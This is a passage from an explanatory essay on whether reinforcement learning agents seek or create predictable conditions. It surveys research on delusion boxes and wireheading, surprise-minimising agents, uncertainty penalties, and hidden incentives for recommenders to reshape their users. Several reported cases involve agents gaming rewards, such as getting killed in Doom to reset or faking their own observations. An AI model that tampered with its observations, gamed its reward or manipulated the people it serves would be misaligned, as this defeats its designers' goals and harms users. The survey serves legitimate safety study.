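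One answer is that the robot may be unable to use what it has learned. Suppose it plans routes with a fast chip that can't represent crates, while a slower program keeps track of failed trips. Replacing the chip would cost 200 and reduce failures to 1%. Fixing the crates in place would do the same for 80, and after 133 trips it would be cheaper than taking the detour. The aisle would then come to fit the chip's false model because changing the aisle costs less than replacing the chip. Sotala's argument that a simpler world saves computation would apply here too.

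But it is the slower program that detects the advantage, and its model does include the crates. This is the strongest case I can find for making the world fit a false model, and it requires an agent that has a better model but needs a lot of computation to plan with it. For an agent with one model that it can easily revise, the sceptic is right.

### Altering observations instead

The robot could avoid both learning and reshaping the world if its reward depended on observations it could fake. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied this possibility with an imaginary *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. Their agents are idealised learners with no limits on computation.

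One of these agents receives its reward, between 0 and 1, as part of what it observes, and it can set the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau calculate that the agent will use the box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence, where r is the average reward it could earn without the box. This threshold is about 67% for an agent that could earn 0.5 without the box and about 91% for one that could earn 0.9.

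An agent rewarded for predicting its next observation will use the box too. It can write itself a simple sequence and then predict it perfectly. This is the extreme case of the incentive that scoring predictions creates. An agent that seeks knowledge won't keep using the box, because it learns little from a sequence it wrote. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems with full proofs.

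Although its designers care about deliveries, a delivery robot rewarded by the count on a parcel scanner can raise that count by scanning the same parcel repeatedly. This might take much less effort than learning about crates or securing them in place.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining an agent's utility in terms of the world it models instead of the observations it receives. The agent first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates:

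u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Each z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. A delivery robot of this kind would estimate how many parcels are on the shelves, given everything it has seen and done. That includes scanning one parcel fifty times, so it would not count those scans as fifty deliveries.

Hibbard proved that an example agent will not alter its observations. Its environment has three yes-or-no variables that follow a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the variable it can't observe directly. It can overwrite its observations of the other two, but then it would miss the disruptions and its guesses would get worse. In a second example, one variable takes a new random value every fourth step. An agent that keeps observing scores 0.875 on average, while one that blinds itself scores 0.5.

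By Hibbard's own account, two examples don't prove that every agent of a broad class will behave this way. The approach also has several requirements:

- The designers have to describe what they value before the agent has learned its model, and the description has to match something in the model. A goal about parcels will fail if the model contains nothing recognisable as a parcel.
- The model has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair.
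- The world has to involve some chance. In a fully deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself.

Hibbard proved that the agent also won't change its utility function to one that rewards faking, provided that it discounts the future at a constant rate, the environment can't read or alter its program, and it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. It can't adopt a more flattering model either, because it has to use the one that best explains its past observations.

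In both of his examples, the agent cannot influence the hidden variables. If the agent in the second example could stop its variable from changing, it would match the variable every time and raise its average score from 0.875 to 1. Defining utility on the modelled world therefore removes the reason to fake observations, but it can leave a reason to make the world less random.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

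The sceptic's advice to correct the model works only if the agent finds the model's mistakes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes situations in game theory where players never find theirs. Each player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens during play. Their beliefs about what would happen if someone played differently can be false, but nobody ever sees evidence against them.

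A single planner can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the robot could use a side aisle that takes 10 steps when clear and 30 when blocked, and it believes that crates block this aisle 60% of the time. It expects the side aisle to take 22 steps on average, so it always goes the long way round, which takes 20. If crates actually block the side aisle only 5% of the time, that route would average 11 steps, 9 fewer than the long way. The robot doesn't discover this because it tests only its prediction for the long way, which is correct.

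If the robot had been too optimistic about the side aisle, it would have driven in and found the crates. Experience therefore tends to expose errors that make a plan look better than it is, but the opposite errors can last indefinitely.

A planner that is aware of its uncertainty may still have this problem. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2024), a university lecture, describes a "turn-off phenomenon" in cautious controllers. A controller that is very unsure of the effect of its actions acts less, so it gets less information and becomes even more uncertain. Ring and Orseau describe an agent that values only its own survival and finds that a certain action deletes its program for one step. It eventually stops trying that action, so it will never find out if the action later becomes safe.

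Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call untested false beliefs of this kind "superstitions" and examine their role in macroeconomics. An agent can discover such beliefs by deliberate probing or by reasoning about other people's motives. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, refined the concept of self-confirming equilibrium for players who use information about payoffs. Similarly, if people would gain nothing by leaving crates in the side aisle, the robot could doubt that they often block it.

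Reshaping the world can also protect a false belief. Suppose the robot believes that fixing the crates in place will cut its failure rate from 10% of trips to 1%, when the true rate is 1% either way. It spends 80 on the work, sees 1% of its trips fail as predicted, and has no reason to suspect that the work was useless. Thirty trips before fixing the crates would probably have exposed the mistake. The chance of thirty trips without a failure is about 74% if the failure rate is 1%, but only 4% if it is 10%. At the true rate, failures on those trips would have cost the robot about 3.

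## Whether reinforcement learning agents seek or create predictable conditions

Researchers have trained agents that keep their surroundings predictable, but the cause of this behaviour is disputed. If Sotala is right, agents should sometimes simplify their environments even when they are rewarded only for a task. If the incentive comes from how agents are scored, they should do so only when their reward includes a term for predictability. The most directly relevant experiments, from 2019 to 2021, included such a term, so they are better evidence of how agents respond to the incentive than of where it comes from.

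### Rewarding agents for familiar states

Kulveit expected an active inference system with no built-in preferences to explore a little and then try to make its environment more predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents that come close to this description. The name stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. The agents had no task to perform, and after each action they received the reward

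r = ln p(s)

Here s is the new state and p(s) is its probability under a model that the agent fits to the states it has seen so far in the same episode (one run of a game or simulation). The agent then updates the model with the new state. In most of the tests, the agent starts a new model each episode.

This model is simpler than a world model. It records which states are common but does not predict the effects of actions, which the policy learns by trial and error.

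The policy receives the current state, the model's parameters, and the number of states seen so far. Without the last two inputs, the policy could not account for the same state bringing different rewards at different times. These inputs also let the policy learn to change the model through the states it visits, because each visit to a state makes that state less surprising later.

Suppose the warehouse robot has checked its aisle ten times and found it blocked five times. A clear aisle then has a probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 0.69 nats. If the robot puts up a barrier and finds the aisle clear on the next ninety checks, the probability rises to 0.95 and the surprise falls to 0.05 nats. But the robot would gain just as much by keeping the aisle blocked with crates.

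The paper illustrates the idea with a robot that builds a shelter to escape changeable weather. That robot is a cartoon, and no agent in the experiments built a shelter. The actual tasks were these:

| Task | What causes surprise | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris on a board 4 squares wide and 10 high | New pieces keep arriving | To clear rows |
| Two scenarios from the shooting game Doom | Enemies throw fireballs | To dodge the fireballs |
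| Humanoid sliding towards a cliff | A fall puts its body in unusual positions | To brace against the ground and stop at the edge |
| Humanoid on a platform moving backwards | The platform carries it off | To jump forward and stay on longer |
| Humanoid on a pedestal | Random forces and flying boxes | To keep its balance |
| Maze with a safe room | Enemies chase it | To find the safe room, but only with an added reward for exploring |

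Berseth and colleagues compared their surprise-minimising agents with two novelty-seeking methods, ICM and RND, and with agents trained directly on the task's own reward. They averaged the game results over six random seeds and the humanoid results over twelve. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent eventually played almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching the agent trained on the game's reward. The novelty-seeking agents made increasingly varied patterns of blocks and played worse over time. In the humanoid tasks, the novelty-seeking agents threw themselves off the cliff and the pedestal.

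These results depended on choosing *unstable* environments, where surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, the estimated entropy of the states was 17.1 under random play and 5.2 for the surprise-minimising agent. In the Atari game River Raid, it was slightly higher for the agent than under random play. Berseth and colleagues expected the method to do badly in most Atari games, which change little unless the player acts.

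The researchers also had to stop the agents from finding easier ways to avoid surprise. In Doom, the agents learned to get killed as soon as possible, because that returned them to a familiar starting position. The researchers made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agents quickly stacked pieces in a single tower to end the game, so the researchers reset the board after each loss but let the episode and its model continue.

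Friston's reply to the dark-room problem was that animals expect more than a dark room. These agents started with no expectations, and they sought the nearest equivalent of a dark room until the researchers removed it. The useful behaviour in the table therefore came from both the reward and an environment with no easier way to reduce surprise. Later humanoid tests suggest that this dependence on the environment doesn't undermine every result. When episodes had a fixed length, so that falling could not end them early, agents still learned to avoid falling from the cliff and pedestal, though they had difficulty learning on the moving platform.

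Most of the behaviour was avoidance or ordinary control. An agent that dodges a fireball leaves the enemy as it was, and a humanoid that keeps its balance changes only its own position. The agent comes closer to reshaping its environment in Tetris, where it can't stop new pieces from arriving but can keep removing them. This is close to what Kirsh called routine maintenance. In the Atari game Carnival, the agent also reduced the number of moving objects on the screen.

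In another test, an agent changed its surroundings to fit a model it already had. Berseth and colleagues filled the model in advance with a picture of a Tetris board showing either a box or a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble the picture. It did this because it was rewarded for the match.

### Steadying other people's behaviour

An agent can also make its surroundings more predictable by influencing the people in them. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, applied the method to electricity use in an office. Each simulated day, their agent received the utility's prices and set its own hourly prices for the workers, who shifted their consumption to cheaper hours. Its task was to reduce the building's energy bill. The researchers added a reward for familiar patterns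 of consumption:

total reward = energy reward + α × ln p(s)

The weight α sets how much predictability counts in the agent's reward. With α at 0.12, the agent reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 for an agent that had only the energy reward. Both ended with the same energy reward. Consumption also varied less from day to day with the predictability term, as the researchers had intended.

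The benefit depended on how heavily the extra term was weighted. At 0.01 it made no noticeable difference, and at 0.25 or more the agent settled on worse prices than it found without the term. The researchers thought too much emphasis on avoiding surprise might have discouraged exploration. Berseth and colleagues had also found that adding a term that discouraged surprise to the task reward could speed up learning, especially in a harder Doom scenario and in learning to walk. In those tasks, surprising events such as falling were usually failures too.

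The office result is a clearer example of an agent reshaping its environment than the fireball-dodging result, because the agent made other people's consumption steadier. But the people were simulated, and were programmed to shift their consumption whenever prices were high. The agent learned to rely on this and moved consumption into a sharp peak just before the expensive hours. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that such peaks would be bad for the electricity grid if many buildings had them. Neither the energy reward nor the surprise term accounted for that harm, so the agent had no reason to prevent it.

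### Charging an agent for information

A surprise-minimising agent with no task may do nothing useful. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, kept the task reward and limited how much information the agent could take from its observations. An encoder, φ, turns each state into a compressed description z, and a model, m, predicts the next description from the current one and the action. The agent maximises

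r + λ [ log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′) ]

where r is the task reward, a is the action, and s′ and z′ are the next state and its description. The bracket is minus the number of bits in the new description that the model didn't predict. The price per bit, λ, adjusts during training to keep the agent within its budget.

Suppose crates block the warehouse aisle on 20% of trips, the model predicts this rate, and the encoder always records whether the aisle is clear. Each visit then uses 0.72 bits on average. The robot could reduce this to zero by taking the long way round or by putting up a barrier. It could also do so by no longer recording crates, but that might lead to collisions. These reductions all count equally in the formula, so the robot's choice depends on how each option affects the task reward.

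On a simulated walking task with 0.3 bits per observation, the method achieved a return of 3,562. The best alternative for compressing observations achieved 1,978, and two simpler ones achieved about 530. The method's policies also performed better when observations were missing, the simulated robot was heavier, or the ground was more slippery.

Two driving tasks show how penalizing agents for using information changes their behaviour. Agents were rewarded for driving as fast as possible without hitting anything. Those with tight limits on information overtook fewer cars, because overtaking requires precise information about where the other cars are. In the second task, which ruled out overtaking, they also left a larger gap to the car ahead. Agents used more bits within 15 metres of another car, and a tightly limited agent kept more than 30 metres away.

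The drivers avoided unpredictability, but the simulator gave them no way to make the other cars more predictable, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have preferred that. Eysenbach and colleagues state that policies using few bits often earn less reward on the tasks they were trained on.

They did prove that an agent with a small enough information budget could stop observing and rely on its model's predictions without losing much return. Its expected return would fall by at most the largest possible return times √(C/2), where C is its budget in bits for the whole episode. A budget of 0.02 bits would limit the loss to a tenth of the largest return. At 2 bits the limit equals the largest return, so the lemma guarantees nothing. It therefore supports only extremely predictable behaviour. Work on predictable and robust control has continued, for example in *Trajectory Entropy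 Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025).

### Keeping away from a model's mistakes

A model can be accurate even if its environment is unpredictable. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, penalised inaccuracy instead. Their agent plans in a learned model and receives a modified reward for each imagined step:

(1 − γ) ln r + ln(p / q) − (1 − γ) ln(1 − γ)

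Here q is the model's probability for the imagined transition and p is the true probability. The last term is a constant. The middle term penalises the policy for relying on transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality.

If the robot's model leaves out crates, the model assigns a probability of 1 to the aisle being clear. When the true probability is 0.8, the robot loses 0.22 each time it imagines driving into the aisle. It loses nothing when it imagines taking the longer route, provided the model is right about that route.

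The agent can't compute p directly, so a classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from imagined ones. If a perfect classifier gives a transition a probability C of being real, ln(C / (1 − C)) equals the middle term. In the aisle, C would be 4/9, which again gives a penalty of 0.22. With a perfect classifier, the agent's total modified reward cannot exceed the logarithm of its true expected return, so a plan with a high modified reward also has a high true expected return.

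The policy and the model both maximise this total, so when outcomes involve chance, the best model is optimistic. If two sequences are equally likely but one brings twice the return, the ideal model gives that one twice the probability of the other. In a grid world where random noise pushed the agent equally in all directions, the learned model predicted that the noise would push the agent towards the goal. The agent learned faster than one that used the correct model. The modified reward prevents this optimism from inflating the estimated return.

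In another grid test, the model had to make the same predictions for every square in a 3-by-3 block, so it couldn't represent the obstacles properly. With the penalty, the agent kept away from the obstacles and reached its goal, but without it, the agent tried to go through a wall and failed.

This is a clear example of avoidance, and also of a planner exploiting an error in its model. The unpenalised agent headed for the wall because its model wrongly predicted a way through, not because it was seeking unpredictable conditions.

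On simulated robots that were still gathering experience, the penalty reduced performance because it discouraged exploration. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore dropped it from the policy's reward and kept only the new way of training the model. That version matched MBPO, a standard model-based method, on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. In a drawer-opening task, MBPO's estimates of future reward became very large, which suggested that its policy was exploiting model errors.

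In one of these tasks, the model showed a puck moving towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it, which the real puck did not do. The model differed from reality because the difference made the task easier to learn, and nothing in the training gave the agent a reason to make the real puck behave that way.

### When an agent can't correct its model

The penalty is more useful in *offline* learning, where an agent has a fixed set of recorded experience and can't collect more. If it exploits a mistake in its model, it never gets the corrective experience. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, addressed this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the reward:

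penalised reward = r − λu

Here u estimates how wrong the model might be for a given state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never less than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalised model can't exceed its return in the real world. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the theoretical value of λ is 99, so a possible 1% error in the transition probabilities would subtract 0.99 from the reward for that step. λ is this large for the same reason that transition errors count so heavily in the simulation lemma.

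Yu and colleagues proved that the policy learned this way is at least as good as the best value of

true return − 2λ × total uncertainty

among all policies. Suppose the long way round has a true return of 80 and a total penalty λu of 1, while the aisle has a true return of 90 and a penalty of 8. The formula gives 78 for the long way and 74 for the aisle. The learned policy must therefore earn at least 78, whichever route it takes.

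The penalty leads to avoidance because the model learned from recorded experience and is reliable only in familiar situations. It could also favour reshaping if the records included barriers with aisles that stayed clear behind them. But if nobody in the records ever put up a barrier, the model would be uncertain about its effects and the penalty would discourage building one. An uncertainty penalty is therefore unlikely to lead an agent to invent ways of simplifying the world, since any new way would be unfamiliar.

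Nobody can calculate the true error in practice, so Yu and colleagues trained several models and used the largest spread that any of them predicted. That spread reflects both randomness and gaps in the models' training data, so a robot could lose reward for entering an aisle where crates appear at random, even if its models predicted their frequency exactly. The robot would then have a reason to reduce the randomness, as in the earlier example of a penalty for prediction error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes the usual penalty as disagreement between models, which reflects gaps in the data and should shrink as more is collected.

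The method did better on average than the same planner without a penalty in 11 of 12 standard tests. The difference was largest when the data came from a simulated ant running straight ahead and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The penalised planner scored 2,530.9, compared with 2,311.9 for the best recorded run and 13.6 for the unpenalised planner. The unpenalised planner may have scored so low because it exploited errors in the model, but the score alone can't establish this. When the task was to make a running robot jump, the unpenalised planner also beat the best recorded run, so model errors don't always do this much damage.

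Caution sometimes prevented the agent from matching good behaviour that was already in its data. On one dataset for a hopping robot, which included recordings from a fully trained policy, simple imitation scored 111.9, the unpenalised planner 56.0 and MOPO 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also observes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data include it.

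Uncertainty penalties remain a common way to handle model errors in offline reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes penalties and similar forms of pessimism as typical.

### Planners that head for uncertainty

An agent that can gather new experience may do better to seek out the places that MOPO would avoid. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trains several predictive models and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, used the same kind of reward in a planner called Plan2Explore. It simulates future situations in its world model and heads for those where five small predictors are likely to disagree,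 so it can seek out novel situations before reaching them.

Suppose five predictors estimate the chance of meeting a crate in an unfamiliar aisle as 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The sample variance is 0.25, so the robot has a reason to visit. After many visits, the predictors may all agree on the true rate of 0.2. The variance is then zero and the robot no longer has this reason to visit, although it still can't predict which trips will meet a crate. Rewarding disagreement therefore encourages the robot to correct its model, but gives it no lasting reason to reduce randomness or seek it out.

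Sekar and colleagues tested the planner on 20 simulated control tasks, with three random seeds. The planner first explored without any task reward, then used its world model to learn each task without further experience. It performed almost as well as Dreamer, a similar agent that had received the task reward throughout. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) also takes this approach, using a world model as a source of curiosity to help a robot collect data that will improve its vision.

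MOPO and Plan2Explore treat nearly the same quantity in opposite ways, and both approaches can be right. Yu and colleagues observe that model errors can drive useful exploration when an agent can learn from them, but can be harmful when it can't. This supports the sceptic's view that an agent that can correct its model should often do so. An agent's attraction to predictable places may therefore depend more on its opportunities to learn than on any general preference for predictability.

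In *Enter the Void*, Sundar, Luo and Wang (2025) gave Dreamer a planner that seeks uncertain outcomes while it performs a task. The agent imagines 256 possible futures and chooses one for its predicted reward and the entropy of the model's predictions. A small additional policy decides when to replan.

Unlike disagreement, entropy remains after the agent has learned the odds. An aisle that is blocked half the time has an entropy of 0.69 nats however often the robot visits. Sundar and colleagues recognise that this could attract the agent to mere randomness, and rely on the reward term to limit the problem.

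Over five seeds, the planner finished random mazes about 50% faster than Dreamer alone by the end of training. Its average return in Crafter, a survival game, was about 20% higher, and it improved results on three of six robot control tasks. But seeking uncertainty may not explain all of these gains. In Crafter, rewarding the replanning policy only for task success worked about as well as rewarding it only for entropy. Only a hopping robot clearly needed the entropy reward. Sticking to a plan seems to have helped too, since agents that replanned at every step did worse in both the mazes and Crafter.

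### Seeking surprise in order to reduce it

The two approaches can also work together. In the maze from *SMiRL*, the doors to the safe room move between episodes, so an agent has to search for them and see unfamiliar things along the way. With the surprise-minimising reward alone, the agent didn't explore enough to reach the room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to accept more surprise early in each episode and had much less later. A novelty bonus also helped the humanoid learn a better walk on the moving platform, but it brought no extra benefit on the cliff or pedestal.

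These rewards don't cancel out because they measure novelty over different periods. The bonus declines as the agent gains experience throughout training, while the surprise model covers only one episode. An agent can therefore explore widely during training and still behave predictably within an episode once it has found a good refuge.

*Robust Predictable Control* suggests that an agent could maximise the information it gathers while exploring and minimise it when improving its policy. The method Look Before You Leap favours high rewards and low entropy, and Sundar and colleagues argue that this preference can suppress exploration early in training.

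Whether an agent explores before it starts avoiding surprise affects whether it reshapes its environment. If it avoids surprise from the beginning, it may never discover the barrier that would make its aisle predictable. An agent that explores first can find the barrier, but it may also learn enough about crates to need the barrier less.

### Whether predictability has to be in the reward

The studies can be sorted by what the agents had reason to maximise and how they behaved:

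| Study | Predictability in the reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berseth and colleagues, Doom, maze and humanoid | Yes | Avoidance or ordinary control |
| Berseth and colleagues, Tetris | Yes | Maintenance of the board, a mild form of reshaping |
| Arnold and colleagues | Yes, alongside energy savings | Reshaping of simulated workers' behaviour |
| Eysenbach and colleagues, *Robust Predictable Control* | Yes, through a charge for information | Avoidance |
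| Eysenbach and colleagues, *Mismatched No More*, grid with obstacles | Yes, through a penalty for model error | Avoidance |
| Eysenbach and colleagues, *Mismatched No More*, simulated robots | No | Neither |
| Yu and colleagues and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* | Yes, through a penalty for uncertainty | Avoidance |
| Unpenalised planners in Yu and colleagues | No | Neither, with signs of exploited errors |
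| Sekar and colleagues and *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* | No, the reward is for disagreement between models | Exploration that corrects the model |
| Sundar and colleagues | No, the planner favours uncertainty | Exploration |

Every agent in the table that clearly sought predictability was rewarded for it or penalized for its absence. This fits the view that the incentive comes from scoring, but it is weak evidence against Sotala, because in most of these environments the agents couldn't simplify anything in a lasting way and often could only avoid unpredictable conditions. For example, a simulated ant can't smooth the ground it runs on, and the driving agents couldn't take other cars off the road.

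Results from two comparison agents hint that predictability can increase without a reward for it. In the office simulation, consumption also became steadier under the agent that had only the energy reward, though later and less so. This is probably because an agent that has settled on good prices sets similar prices each day, and the workers respond similarly. The office may therefore have become more predictable as a by-product of the agent learning its task.

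The Tetris results are harder to interpret. The agent trained only to avoid losing played about as well as the one trained to avoid surprise, and playing Tetris well requires clearing rows. We therefore can't tell from a tidy board whether an agent was trying to avoid losing or to keep its surroundings familiar.

To tell these apart, an experiment would need an environment in which greater predictability doesn't always improve task success. Researchers could reward a robot only for deliveries and let it put up barriers in two aisles, one on its route and one that it never uses. If it put a barrier only in the aisle on its route, ordinary planning would be enough to explain the behaviour. They could then give it an accurate model of the crates and see whether it still built that barrier. If it did, its reason would be to reduce randomness or save computation, because it would no longer have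 a false prediction to make true. None of the agents in the table had such a choice.

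## Whether training produces the incentive when designers did not intend it

The agents in the last section that clearly sought predictable conditions did so because researchers had put predictability into their rewards. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a learner could acquire a similar incentive by accident. One of their examples is a news recommender whose designers measure how accurately it predicts what people will click. It can become more accurate by learning about its readers, as the designers intend, but also by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

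*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. Here, the recommendations change who visits the site and could also change what the same people like to read. Such shifts aren't always harmful. For example, a collision-warning system is meant to make drivers brake in time, which changes the system's own inputs.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues separate three claims that are easy to run together when people say that a learner has an incentive:

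- The incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

The warehouse forecaster has an incentive to get the aisle closed, because its total score would rise. If training corrects each forecast only for its own error, the incentive stays hidden. If the manager starts to run twenty forecasters and keeps whichever scores best each month, the incentive may be revealed, even though the scoring rule hasn't changed. The forecasters may still not pursue it if none of them ever happens to get the aisle closed.

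A *causal influence diagram* can help find where an agent might have an incentive. Its arrows link the agent's decision, other variables in the world and the agent's utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. A recommender's choice of posts affects users' opinions, which affect their clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to influence opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that it might show posts that stir up strong emotions, because emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict.

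The path has to start at the agent's decision. An earlier definition, in Everitt, Ortega and colleagues' *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), lacked this requirement. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that the earlier definition counted changes an agent could never bring about. For example, a recommender might get more clicks if its users had held different opinions before they arrived, but it can't change those earlier opinions.

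A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, and the diagram contains no quantities that would show how strong the incentive is. It also leaves out much of the training method. Krueger and colleagues designed two small tests to find out which training methods reveal an incentive that is known to be present.

### A worse guess now for an easier one later

In the prediction test, a learner receives no inputs and guesses two numbers at every step. Both numbers have a mean of zero. The first has a variance of σ² in one state of the environment and zero in the other, while the second always has a variance of 1. The loss is squared error, so the best guess for the current step is always 0 for both numbers. But whenever the second guess is above 0.5, the first number will have no variance at the next step.

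A guess of g for the second number has an expected squared error of 1 + g². Guessing above 0.5 therefore adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now and removes σ² from it at the next step. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 for both numbers has a total expected error of 2 per step. A learner that keeps its second guess just above 0.5 reduces this to about 1.25.

This is the same trade-off as in the forecaster's false announcement at noon. The second guess gets worse instead of coming true, but in exchange the environment becomes less random.

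Ordinary training by gradient descent passes the test. It adjusts each guess to reduce the error on the numbers that have just appeared, which pulls the second guess towards 0. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way to tune learning algorithms. It trains many learners side by side. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stays the same, but a learner whose second guess has drifted above 0.5 now has a lower error than the others, so its parameters spread. With large populations, second guesses rose well above those of learners trained without this method.

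### An agent that plays against its own past

Designers who want to rule out such bargains might make the learner myopic. The other test checks whether that works. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and on its previous one, which it can't observe:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

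Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 but lowers the next one by 1, so an agent should cooperate if its discount factor is above 1/2. Constant cooperation earns 0 a step, and constant defection earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so a properly myopic agent defects every time. Cooperation counts as failure because it gives up present reward for later reward that the designers gave no weight.

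Plain learners passed the test again, but agents under population-based training often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the intervals between copying steps were short. A large population is more likely to contain an exceptional cooperator, and short intervals create more chances to copy it.

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that copying works on a longer time-scale than learning. Each agent learns only from its present reward, but by the time copying happens, an agent that has been cooperating is benefiting from its earlier cooperation, so it is more likely to be copied. To test this, they replaced the copying with an outer algorithm that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Agents then cooperated only when T was more than 1.

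That can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1. The other explanation is that an agent's choices are correlated over time. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards.

An example with five agents shows how this can keep cooperation going. All five are cooperating and earning 0 when one starts to defect. It earns 1/2, so training replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2 because it defected the step before. Soon both have defected the step before, so they earn less than the cooperators, and training replaces them with copies of cooperators.

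Correlation can also mislead a single agent. In *Q-learning*, an agent estimates the value of each action from experience and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If the agent gives future rewards no weight, the estimate is the action's average reward. If its previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent with a habit mostly repeats its previous action, so most of its rewards are 0 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting. Cooperating can then look about as good as defecting.

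In three of the first five runs that Krueger and colleagues report, such an agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Agents mostly cooperated in ten of the 30 runs overall, and cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. But this happened only when the researchers gave the agent a false first memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The Q-learning runs therefore show that correlation can overcome myopia, but they don't establish that this happens often.

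A causal diagram of one choice and its immediate reward would not reveal this failure. The reward depends on the previous choice, and the diagram has no arrow from the agent's current choice to that previous one, but the agent behaves as if its current choice could affect it.

### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which places several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a robot put up a barrier and worked in another warehouse the next day, a different robot would benefit from the clear aisle. Swapping also breaks the correlation, because a different learner made the previous choice in each copy.

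In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under plain training, and every Q-learning agent passed. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a more realistic setting, a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives and the recommender, a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, chooses the top article. Readers of that type always become more interested in the article's topic, and they become more or less likely to visit depending on how much the article interests them. The site's readership therefore changes under any training method, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would make it change more.

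Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders, both with and without copying the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. With copying, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests both changed sooner, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the readers typically belonged to one type.

A more accurate recommender might change its readers more simply because it is better at its job, so recommenders should be compared at equal accuracy. On that comparison, recommenders trained with copying changed their readers more than plainly trained ones only when accuracy was above 60%, and slightly less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive revealed by copying. The pattern held as long as the types of reader were about equally common at first and the mix of readers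 changed faster than their interests.

Context swapping had little effect on these changes, and without copying it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this environment because the 20 sites diverge, so a recommendation that is good on one site may be bad on another. This is a serious limitation, since most settings where a learner can cause lasting change will diverge in the same way.

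Everitt and colleagues propose changing the objective. They would reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, provided that the separate model's predictions don't already reflect the effects of earlier posts.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, pointed out that Krueger and colleagues had not studied the kind of algorithm that media companies were adopting, which uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a long period. Its objective includes later clicks by design, so the incentive to change users is not hidden, even if no designer wants users to change.

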